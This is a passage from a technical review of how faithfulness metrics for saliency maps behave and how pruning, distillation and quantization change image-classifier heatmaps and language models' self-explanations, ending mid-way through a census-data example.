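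Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, using 11 fill-ins that included single values, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill-in, so a researcher could choose a fill-in that favours a particular method.

Even in a linear model, which feature matters more can depend on how the test changes the input. If the score is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.1, 1), replacing x₁ with zero changes the score by 0.3 and replacing x₂ with zero changes it by 1, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. Both rankings are correct because they measure the effects of different changes. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, gradient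 × input and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score when features are replaced with zero, while the plain gradient gets it when noise is added to them.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found a worrying reason. They measured how unusual each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from an image with no original pixels, so the map that scores highest is the one that most quickly turns it back into something the network recognises.

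None of the fill-ins tested was neutral. Networks confidently labelled most images made entirely of fill-in, and the fill-ins that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. A generative model can paint in something realistic, but this can put the removed evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model is likely to replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute a special fill-in image for each network, one that brings the activations in its last hidden layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images, but two networks being compared would then also differ in their fill-ins.

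Møller and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and tried three fill-ins on one network. Their own method's score ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, but the three methods they compared always ranked in the same order. However, those methods' scores were far apart, and one method had learned to optimise these scores. Small shifts are more likely to change the order when there are more than 15 methods and many have similar scores.

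The fill-in is one of several choices that affect the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, also lists the size of the pieces removed and whether one records confidence in the predicted label or the correct one. The choice of label matters most for images the network misclassifies, because the two labels then differ.

### Bad maps with good scores

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. The maps (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) therefore get the same scores on any network, even though they could look very different as heatmaps. The first suggests that a single patch dominates, while the second suggests that all three matter about equally.

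Some metrics do use the map's values, but they have other weaknesses. Average Drop multiplies each pixel of the photograph by its map value, from 0 to 1, and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A small drop is supposed to mean that the map has kept the important regions. But a map of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tried a map that was 0.5 at all but two pixels, which does little more than darken the photograph. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, it scored about as well as real explanation methods. It also scored well on a combined metric that penalises maps for highlighting too much.

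ROAD, a deletion-type metric that replaces deleted pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours, correctly gave this map a low score. Insertion has a milder bias towards large regions. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion tended to favour broader maps and ranked methods differently from deletion.

Even a good score on a sound metric supports only a limited claim. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to raise the network's confidence along one sequence of images, but not that the network processes those images internally as it does the whole photograph.

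### Do faithfulness metrics agree?

Different metrics can rank the same maps in different orders even when there is no problem with the values that replace removed features. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this by comparing three maps on three criteria, using a model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Infidelity treats each feature's value in the map as a prediction of how far the score falls when that feature alone is switched off, and averages the squared errors. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the two top-ranked features stay on, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only those two are switched off.

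| Map | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is best by one criterion. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of 1 out of 20, because the effect of each feature in this model depends on which others are on.

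Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims about the model. The explanation's purpose can then help to choose a criterion. The claim that a classifier needs the source tag to recognise a horse should be tested by removing the tag (comprehensiveness), and the claim that the horse alone is enough should be tested by removing everything else (sufficiency).

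Metrics disagree less often when they have more in common. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on four networks that read documents such as forms and receipts. Five faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in much the same order. A sixth correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity, which measures whether the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed, didn't correlate with any of the others.

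Neither exception seems to reflect a deep disagreement. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test, and the result here was nearly always no because a little noise in the curve is enough to fail it. Infidelity gave almost every method the same score. The agreement among the other metrics calls for some caution, because Saifullah and colleagues used the same fill-ins and the same groups of features throughout, which removes the source of disagreement that Picard and colleagues found important.

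Studies that vary more of the procedure have found less agreement. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that insertion, deletion, ROAD and ROAR usually rank methods differently. ROAR removes the top pixels from every training image and trains a new network on what is left. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend reporting several metrics and where they disagree.

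One way to choose between metrics is to test them on images where only one region is relevant to the label. Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles on crowded cartoon backgrounds unrelated to the label, and trained networks that recognised the shapes with about 99% accuracy. They checked which metrics gave the best scores to the maps that best matched the shape. Average Drop, a widely used metric, did worst. ROAD and a new metric based on it did best on two datasets of this kind. The test assumes that a faithful map covers the whole shape, but a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map of that corner alone would be faithful but would match the shape poorly.

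### An early demonstration in compression

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* that compression can change a network's saliency maps even for images it still classifies correctly. They compressed a VGG16 network trained to name the objects in everyday photographs. They used pruning, which deletes weights or whole filters, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. They then computed Grad-CAM maps and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

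Overlap is the chance, in per cent, that a random pixel on the object has a higher map value than a random pixel off it, so a random map would score 50. Peak accuracy is the share of maps whose highest value falls on the object. Both measures use only images that each network had classified correctly. In the table, prediction quality is average precision, the ranking measure from the horse experiment, averaged over all kinds of object.

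| | Original | Distilled | Distilled with map matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.22 million | 0.29 million | 0.29 million |
| Prediction quality | 91.83 | 76.91 | 80.86 |
| Overlap with the object | 88.79 | 78.74 | 88.06 |
| Peak on the object | 80.21 | 67.26 | 79.12 |
| Cosine similarity to the original's maps | – | 0.563 | 0.842 |

Pruning had a similar but smaller effect. After Park and colleagues removed 97% of the weights in repeated rounds, overlap was 84.13 and peak accuracy was 75.43.

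The distilled network was much worse at the task, so these results are not evidence that maps change while performance stays the same. Keeping only the correctly classified images helps, but each network was correct on a different set of images. Their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, provide better evidence. Pruning 60% of a network's weights hardly changed its accuracy (73.37% before and 73.31% after), but overlap fell from 81.64 to 76.01. Peak accuracy fell only from 91.90 to 91.21, and the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.975. So even for one network and one method, whether the maps changed much depends on the measure. These figures also include misclassified images, because the outlines came with labels that the researchers couldn't use.

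As with IoU, unrelated maps can have a cosine similarity well above 0, because Grad-CAM values are never negative and both maps may highlight the centre. Park and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet maps changed less because most of those photographs have one object in the middle.

### What does matching the maps restore?

To preserve the maps, Park and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the small network's map Mₛ and the original's map Mₜ:

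L = L(labels) + β‖Mₛ/‖Mₛ‖ − Mₜ/‖Mₜ‖‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a map, so the term compares the patterns of the two maps and ignores their strength. The version shown in the table also drops random channels from the maps during training to stop the small network from imitating the original's maps only superficially.

This objective has the same form as the one Heo and colleagues used to produce misleading maps, but with a different target. Once a network has been trained to produce a certain map, the map is weak evidence of how the network makes decisions. The network might have learned to use the same parts of the image as the original network, or only to produce gradients that yield the target map.

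Park and colleagues report three findings that favour the first explanation. Map matching improved the small network's predictions, which we would not expect from a purely cosmetic change. Maps from methods not used in training also moved back towards the object. With LRP, for example, overlap was 85.29 for the original, 79.60 after ordinary distillation and 82.46 after distillation with matching. Finally, in a ROAR test on a somewhat larger distilled network, removing the pixels its maps highlighted hurt a newly trained classifier almost as much as removing the pixels highlighted by the original's maps.

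These findings are inconclusive. The recovery with LRP was only about half complete. Park and colleagues also used the version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues showed that this version is insensitive to the last layers. The ROAR test shows that the highlighted pixels contain information about the object, but it measures how a different network uses them. A more direct test would have been to cover the object or the background and run the distilled network itself.

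The overlap scores have a more basic limitation, because they compare a map with what a person expects to see. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that relies on a small cross at the bottom of the X-rays, much as the horse classifier relied on the source tag. A map that highlighted the cross would be faithful, but a doctor would call it bad, and its overlap with the tumour would be zero.

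Lower overlap after compression could therefore mean that the small network relies more on the background, and its maps may faithfully show this. It could also mean that Grad-CAM describes the small network less well. Park and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that limited capacity forces small networks to use shortcuts, but their measurements are consistent with both.

Overlap with the object can't replace fidelity to the original maps either. After map matching, the maps of a distilled network with half the original's channels again overlapped the object about as well as the original's did, scoring 88.89 against 88.79. But the cosine similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.859, so the maps still differed.

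### Later findings on distillation and pruning

Later work separates the effect of distillation from the effect of size. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks with a tenth as many weights as the original network to recognise 50 kinds of object. They varied the balance between learning from the original's outputs and learning from the correct labels, and trained five networks for each mixture. The original was 81.45% accurate, and the small networks averaged between 80.46% and 84.43%, depending on the mixture.

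The networks that learned only from the original's outputs were the most accurate, but among the small networks, those that learned only from the labels generally had the best maps, in both faithfulness and overlap with the object. The label-trained networks had the same design and size as the distilled ones, so size alone can't explain the difference. Networks trained on both outputs and labels tended to have the worst overlap.

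Two metrics based on removing pixels gave conflicting results for the original network. Its maps were more faithful than those of the small networks on one metric but strikingly poor on the other. Wilfling and colleagues had trained the small networks on images with blacked-out patches so that the altered test images would differ less from the training images. They used a ready-made original network, and if it had not been trained this way, the comparison was not quite fair. They describe their study as small, with one pair of network designs and one dataset.

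Pruning a network often leaves its explanations about as faithful as before. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that label every pixel of a street or indoor scene, some of which also estimate distances and the angles of surfaces. They measured faithfulness by removing patches in the order given by Grad-CAM and calculating how much the output changed. Removing individual weights hardly affected the faithfulness scores, even when only 10% of the weights remained. Removing whole channels or filters lowered the scores at high levels of pruning, where the networks also became much worse at their tasks.

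Park and colleagues measured different quantities, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. Demetriou and colleagues tested whether each pruned network's maps described that network, without comparing them to the original's maps. If pruning makes a network use new evidence and its maps show this correctly, faithfulness stays high while fidelity to the original falls. However, Demetriou and colleagues used only one faithfulness metric, and such a score also depends on how much redundant evidence the network has, as with AND and OR.

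Pruning sometimes appears to improve explanations. Demetriou and colleagues cite a study by Weber and colleagues in which people rated maps from moderately pruned networks above those from the full networks. These ratings have the same limitation as overlap with an object, since people may prefer a map that looks right to one that is faithful. Demetriou and colleagues also cite PruneGrad, a method by Khakzar and colleagues that produced more faithful maps by quantitative measures. PruneGrad prunes the network separately for each input, so its success doesn't show that a permanently pruned network would have better maps.

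## How much do heatmaps change when a network is quantized?

How much quantization changes a heatmap depends on the network, the number of bits, the attribution method and how the software chooses the rounded values. With 8-bit weights, one network's LIME maps had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals, while another's had only 0.23.

### Rounding and clipping

A full-precision weight takes up 32 bits of memory. With b bits, software can store only 2ᵇ different values, which is 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. The usual method spaces these values evenly over a range from xₘᵢₙ to xₘₐₓ. The distance between neighbouring values is the scale:

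s = (xₘₐₓ − xₘᵢₙ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

To store a number x, the software divides it by the scale, adds an offset and rounds to a whole number:

q = round(x/s + z), where z = −xₘᵢₙ/s

The offset z, or zero point, is the whole number that stands for 0. When the network runs, the stored q stands for the value s(q − z).

For example, suppose the weights of a layer range from −1.19 to 1.36, and one of them is 0.437.

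| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Zero point | 119 | 7 |
| Stored number for 0.437 | 163 | 10 |
| Value it stands for | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Error | 0.003 | 0.073 |

Rounding can shift a weight by up to half the scale, so the largest possible error is 0.005 at 8 bits and 0.085 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between −0.085 and 0.085 becomes 0, which removes the connection.

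Clipping replaces each number outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Clipping a few extreme values can be worthwhile because they stretch the range. If the layer also had a single weight of 3.91, widening the range to include it would double the 4-bit scale to 0.34, and all the other weights would be rounded more coarsely. Clipping that weight to 1.36 keeps the scale at 0.17 but introduces one large error.

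### When to round, and what to round

Post-training quantization rounds a network after training and usually needs only a small set of calibration images to choose the scales. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so the weights can adapt to it.

Rounding is a staircase function. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so it can't be used to adjust the weights during training. *Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks* (Rezabeyk, Beigzad et al., 2024) describes the standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it had a gradient of 1 inside the quantization range and 0 outside.

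Quantization-aware training changes a network through both rounding and further training. Further training alone can change heatmaps, so a difference from the original network's heatmaps may not be due to rounding.

Quantization can round only the weights, or it can also round the activations, the values that units pass to the next layer. Rounding only the weights leaves an ordinary network with slightly different weights, so gradient-based methods work as usual. Rounding the activations as well makes the output change in steps, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. Researchers then have to compute gradient maps with something like the straight-through estimator, and the maps describe a smooth approximation of the quantized network. LIME doesn't have this problem because it needs only the outputs.

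Rounding each weight to the nearest available value can change a unit's output more than necessary. Greedy path-following quantization (GPFQ) goes through a unit's weights one at a time and chooses each rounded value to offset the errors made so far on the calibration data. Suppose a unit has two weights of 0.437 and both inputs are 1, so its output is 0.874. The 4-bit values are the multiples of 0.17 from the example above.

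| | Rounded weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.437 and 0.437 | 0.874 |
| Nearest value | 0.51 and 0.51 | 1.02 |
| GPFQ | 0.51 and 0.34 | 0.85 |

After GPFQ rounds the first weight to 0.51, the output is 0.073 too high. It therefore lowers the target for the second weight to 0.437 − 0.073 = 0.364, which it rounds to 0.34. This brings the output much closer to the original, but the two inputs no longer have equal gradients. A gradient map would now show the first as 1.5 times as important as the second. A procedure that protects the output can therefore change a heatmap's pattern more than simple rounding would.

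### Five networks and two attribution methods

Rabbi and colleagues used GPFQ to round the weights of five convolutional networks to 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (INT4), without rounding the activations. They started with networks trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on two two-label tasks. One task used 1,250 photographs of pizza and steak, and the other 1,000 photographs of bikes and bicycles from a Bangladeshi collection of vehicle images.

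For each image, they computed Grad-CAM and LIME maps at each precision and compared them with the full-precision maps. The table shows average Pearson correlations over both tasks.

| | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
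| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

DenseNet161's maps hardly changed, even at 4 bits. EfficientNet-B0's maps changed the most, and at 4 bits its LIME maps had almost no linear relationship to the originals. MobileNetV2's maps appeared fairly stable with Grad-CAM but unstable with LIME.

How much the heatmaps appear to change also depends on the similarity measure. VGG19's LIME maps at 4 bits had a correlation of 0.831 with the originals, but the IoU of the top 20% of pixels was only 0.439, which means that about 39% of the most important pixels had changed.

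The average correlation can also be high when a few heatmaps change a lot. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlations at 8 bits had a mean of 0.977 and a standard deviation of 0.147, which is large for values that cannot exceed 1. Correlations near 0 for about 2.4% of the images and near 1 for the rest would produce these figures. For LIME, the standard deviation was only 0.008, so the maps changed slightly for most images.

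Rabbi and colleagues also tested whether 8-bit maps stayed closer to the originals than 4-bit maps did. For each image, they subtracted the 4-bit similarity from the 8-bit similarity. They then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. With LIME correlations, d was 3.12 for ResNet18, 0.88 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.45 for DenseNet161.

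These d values depend on both the size of the difference and its consistency across images. DenseNet161's average LIME correlation fell by 0.003 between 8 and 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's fell by 0.119. The second drop is about 40 times as large, but its d is only twice as high because EfficientNet-B0's results varied much more from image to image.

Rounding does not seem to be the only cause of the differences. DenseNet161's 8-bit and 4-bit Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.995 with each other, higher than either had with the full-precision maps. The LIME maps showed the same pattern. If rounding were the only cause, we would expect the 8-bit maps to be closer to the full-precision maps than to the 4-bit maps, because 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller than 4-bit ones. Some step common to both quantized versions, such as part of the conversion, may also have changed the maps slightly.

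The low LIME scores are hard to interpret because Rabbi and colleagues do not report how well repeated LIME runs on the same network correlate. If two runs on the unchanged EfficientNet-B0 had a correlation of only 0.3, 0.228 would be weak evidence of any effect from quantization. DenseNet161's scores show that LIME can be very stable, but its stability may differ between networks. When covering patches hardly changes a network's output, sampling noise is larger relative to the effects LIME measures.

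Rabbi and colleagues also mention a "marginal reduction in classification accuracy", but they give no table of accuracy and no figures for how often the networks' predictions agreed. They separately examine flipped inputs and deletion and insertion scores. Without the accuracy and agreement figures, readers can't tell whether the networks whose heatmaps changed most were also those whose predictions changed most.

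### Is it the architecture?

Rabbi and colleagues attribute DenseNet161's stability to its dense connections, which pass each layer's output directly to many later layers. They attribute EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity to compound scaling, a rule for setting a network's depth, width and image resolution together. They did not test either explanation by changing that feature alone, and the five networks differ in many other ways.

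An earlier study by Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2024), *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception*, casts doubt on the explanation for DenseNet. It compared maps from six networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. The table compares its 8-bit correlations with the Grad-CAM results from Rabbi and colleagues.

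| Architecture | Rabbi and colleagues | Kerkouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.982 (VGG19) | 0.88 (VGG-16) |
| DenseNet | 0.977 (DenseNet161) | 0.56 (DenseNet-121) |
| ResNet | 0.878 (ResNet18) | 0.61 (ResNet-50) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.46 |
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | – | 0.89 |

EfficientNet-B0 had the lowest correlation in both studies, and VGG was among the most stable networks in both. But DenseNet had one of the best results in one study and the second worst in the other. The two DenseNets have the same pattern of connections, so that pattern alone can't keep heatmaps stable.

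Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Kerkouri and colleagues rounded activations as well as weights, and their networks chose among 1,000 labels instead of two. The studies also used different sizes of DenseNet and ResNet. Anyone choosing a network for a device therefore can't rely on a ranking from a study whose procedure differs from their own.

It is also unclear why EfficientNet-B0's heatmaps are sensitive to quantization. Kerkouri and colleagues suggest the reason is that it has few weights, about 5.3 million compared with 138 million for VGG-16. But SqueezeNet has even fewer, and its maps were the most stable in their study.

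The 16-bit results help show whether rounding caused the changes. With 16 bits, the scale is 257 times finer than with 8, so rounding should hardly matter. Yet even at 16 bits, the correlation with full-precision maps was only 0.75 for EfficientNet-B0. For VGG-16 it was 0.88 at both 16 and 8 bits, so something other than rounding probably caused much of the change in its maps. For ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.94 at 16 bits to 0.61 at 8, which is much better evidence that coarser rounding changed the maps.

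Kerkouri and colleagues also compared each heatmap with a separate network's map of the most prominent object in the photograph. DenseNet-121's heatmaps had a correlation of 0.31 with these object maps at full precision and 0.29 at 8 bits. The two sets of heatmaps located the object about equally well, even though their correlation with each other was only 0.56.

A second measure in the study seems to show that quantization makes heatmaps match the object much better, but the figures are inconsistent. The measure scales each map to a total of 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel. One minus the result is a distance between the maps. The averages for VGG-16 give these distances:

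- from the full-precision map to the object map, 0.56
- from the 16-bit map to the object map, 0.33
- from the full-precision map to the 16-bit map, 0.07

The distance from the full-precision map to the object map through the 16-bit map would then be 0.07 + 0.33 = 0.40, less than the direct distance of 0.56. This is impossible for a true distance, even when averaged over the same images. The apparent improvement is therefore not good evidence that quantized networks focus more on the object.

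Another early study, *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment* (Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin, 2023), did find that quantized networks' maps located objects in ImageNet photographs better than the original networks' maps. The study used EigenCAM, which finds the strongest overall pattern in a layer's activations. EigenCAM does not use the target class, so its maps can show where a network responds to an image but not which regions support a particular label.

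### Which layers change the map?

Quantizing a network one layer at a time can show where the changes in its heatmaps come from. Chung, Kim and Choi (2025) did this with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, using 500 ImageNet photographs. They rounded the first layer to 4 bits, then the first two, and so on until they had quantized the whole network. At each stage, they compared the new Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP maps with the originals, using Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and SSIM.

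They also measured how much quantization had changed the activations. If aⱼ is one of a layer's N activations in the original network and âⱼ is the same activation in the partly quantized one, the error is

√((1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ − âⱼ)²)

Chung and colleagues expected the maps to change most where this error was largest, but they found no such relationship. The error grew most in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and in the middle layers of VGG-16. The early layers affected the similarity of the maps most, even though their errors were small. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest storing the early layers more precisely and rounding the later ones more aggressively.

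A small early error could matter more because every later layer processes its effects. However, the order of the experiment could produce a similar result. Suppose each layer added the same amount of independent noise to the map, with a variance equal to that of the original map. After k layers, the correlation with the original would be 1/√(1 + k):

| Layers quantized | Correlation with the original map | Drop |
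|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Quantizing the first layer appears to do the most damage, although all three layers add equal noise. Starting from the last layer, or quantizing a single layer and leaving the others unchanged, would help separate the effect of a layer's position from the effect of the order in which the layers are quantized.

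The measure of activation error is also limited because it accounts for the number of activations in a layer but not their typical size. An error of 0.1 is serious if the activations are around 0.2 and negligible if they are around 10. Errors in deeper layers might look larger just because the activations there are larger.

LRP maps changed the least of the three kinds. That stability alone doesn't show that LRP describes quantized networks more accurately than the other methods, because some versions of LRP hardly respond to the last layers at all, as Sixt and colleagues showed.

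Chung and colleagues also say that 4-bit networks focus more on irrelevant parts of the image. Their evidence is a set of example maps, which shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Keeping maps stable during training

Some researchers have tried to protect heatmaps by taking them into account during training. Rezabeyk and colleagues combined quantization-aware training with a method that blanks out the pixels with the lowest gradients and penalises the network if its output changes:

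L = L(labels) + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

Here x̃ is the image with those pixels blanked out, and KL measures how much the two sets of output probabilities differ. The network learns to depend mainly on the pixels that its gradient map ranks highest. The tests used handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, with 4 bits, 2 bits and a mixture of the two.

Networks quantized to fewer bits had less clear heatmaps and lower accuracy, so these results don't show that heatmaps can get worse while accuracy stays the same. A less clear heatmap is also not necessarily less faithful.

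*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) reports that quantized networks for endoscopic images kept clinically acceptable accuracy and that their saliency maps still identified diagnostically important regions. Two maps can both highlight a lesion and still rank the pixels within it differently, so this result is compatible with the large changes that Rabbi and colleagues measured for some networks.

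*qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer trained to keep its own attribution maps stable under 8-bit quantization. During training, the method runs a quantized version and a matching full-precision version of the network side by side. The attribution part of the objective is

L(maps) = ½ JS(A₁, A₂) + ½ JS(A_q, A_fp)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two maps are identical. A₁ and A₂ are maps from two stages of the quantized network's processing, while A_q and A_fp are the final maps of the quantized and full-precision versions. The first term penalizes differences between the two stages' maps, and the second penalizes differences between the final quantized and full-precision maps.

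The training algorithm balances this objective against accuracy. It rescales the gradient of the map objective to the length of the classification gradient, and modifies it if the two conflict. As with map matching in distillation, the resulting similarity is weak evidence that the quantized network makes decisions in the same way.

### Explanations written by quantized language models

Recent studies have measured how quantization affects self-explanations, which are the explanations language models write for their own answers. Self-explanations are a different kind of evidence from heatmaps because the model generates them as text, whereas an attribution method computes a heatmap from the model's outputs or gradients. Quantization could change either a model's explanations or how it chooses its answers without changing the other.

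Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested six models with between 7 and 72 billion weights. They rounded only the weights, to 4 or 8 bits, using three post-training methods:

- **GPTQ** works through the model layer by layer and uses estimates of how sensitive the output is to each weight.
- **AWQ** scales up the most influential weights before rounding, to protect them from large errors.
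- **bitsandbytes** keeps unusually large values at 16 bits and rounds the rest.

The models explained their answers with written accounts of their reasoning and with counterfactual examples, in which a model edits the input so that its own answer should change. Researchers can check a counterfactual by giving the edited text back to the model.

They tested the written explanations in two ways. In the first test, they biased the model towards an answer by adding examples to the prompt, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect the bias. The second test, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP values to compare how parts of the input contributed to the answer with how they contributed to the explanation. Its score runs from −1 to 1.

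On average, quantization lowered the result of the first test by 3.4% and the CC-SHAP score by 0.05. The faithfulness of counterfactuals fell by 1.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effects are usually moderate but can be large for particular combinations of model and method.

Averages can hide large changes in individual cases. After Qwen2.5-14B was quantized with 4-bit GPTQ, its share of faithful explanations in the bias test fell from 90.0% to 41.8% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its CC-SHAP score on the same task rose from 0.819 to 0.895. Someone who used only CC-SHAP would conclude that the explanations had become more faithful.

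In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the models to identify the important parts of an input, then checked the answers against the models' behaviour. This is the part of the study closest to a heatmap, but the models still generate the importance ratings as text. The table shows the share of faithful answers at full precision and the average change across the quantized versions.

| Model | Faithful at full precision | Average change in percentage points |
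|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.8% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.2% | −2.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 44.2% | −4.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.4% | −2.5 |

The two smallest models lost the most. But the models often failed the check even at full precision, and for most of them the differences between models were larger than the effect of quantization.

In a study, 48 participants rated the trustworthiness of the models' written explanations. The average rating for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 3.47 out of 5 at full precision to between 2.96 and 3.06 after quantization. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average was 3.41 at full precision and ranged from 2.55 to 3.51 across the quantized versions. These ratings measure how convincing participants found the explanations, not whether the explanations correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

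The measured effect on counterfactuals is less certain than the averages suggest. An earlier paper, *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported how often Qwen2.5-7B's edits changed its answer on the same sentence task. The two papers disagree about whether quantization helped or hurt:

| Paper | Full precision | Quantized versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 82.0% | 72.0–76.6% |
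| 2026 | 64.8% | 65.4–68.6% |

Both papers report the same fluency values for these edits, which suggests that they scored the same texts in different ways. If so, the difference in scoring alone reversed the apparent effect of quantization.

In the earlier paper, 4-bit GPTQ also reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on factual questions from 73.08% to 25.20%, even though the model's score on the sentence task rose from 69.5% to 78.5%. Its unusual result in the later bias test may therefore reflect wider damage that the sentence task did not reveal.

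Quantizing a model to fewer bits doesn't always do more harm. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1–4%, but an 8-bit version of Phi-2, a small language model, lost 17% on movie reviews. They found no drastic change when they compared neurons. However, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that features inside two other language models became steadily less like the originals as the number of bits fell.

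## Does a changed heatmap after quantization mean changed reasoning?

A changed heatmap may reflect changed reasoning, but it can also have other causes. The explanation method may give a different map each time it runs, the two maps may explain different labels, or rounding may have changed every class score by the same amount. Conversely, a method that hardly responds to the network can return a stable map even when the reasoning has changed.

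### The case for changed reasoning

Rabbi and colleagues observe that quantization hardly lowers accuracy but greatly changes the heatmaps of some networks. Because they treat a heatmap as a record of the evidence behind a decision, they conclude that a network can keep its answers while its reasons change. They write that at 4 bits, EfficientNet-B0's input-level reasoning "bears almost no linear relationship to its full-precision counterpart".

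In one of their examples, the full-precision EfficientNet-B0 labelled a photograph of a bicycle with a confidence of 0.924, and Grad-CAM highlighted the bicycle's frame. At 8 bits, the highlighted area spread out and confidence fell to 0.539. VGG19 and DenseNet161 kept a confidence of 1.00 at every precision, and their maps stayed on the bicycle's wheel and lower body.

The drop in confidence is direct evidence that EfficientNet-B0 responds differently to this photograph, but not that it uses different parts of it. A small change in a bias could lower confidence just as much without affecting which parts matter.

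Rabbi and colleagues also examined flipped inputs, here meaning images that the original network classified correctly and the quantized one did not. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps for these images were usually negatively correlated. They infer that when quantization causes an error, the quantized network has usually relied on different regions of the image, rather than relying on the same regions and assigning a different label.

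Chung and colleagues make a similar claim about 4-bit networks, but they propose that coarse rounding erases the small differences between weights that attribution methods need to produce meaningful maps. That would explain why the maps get worse, but the network could still make decisions in much the same way.

### How much would the map change anyway?

LIME and the usual versions of SHAP draw random samples, so their explanations can vary between runs even when the model and input stay the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation in an experiment that coarsened an input feature instead of a network's weights.

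The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel trained it once and left it unchanged. He sorted people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 groups and replaced each age with the midpoint of its group before passing it to the model. With three groups of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 got the age 29.2.

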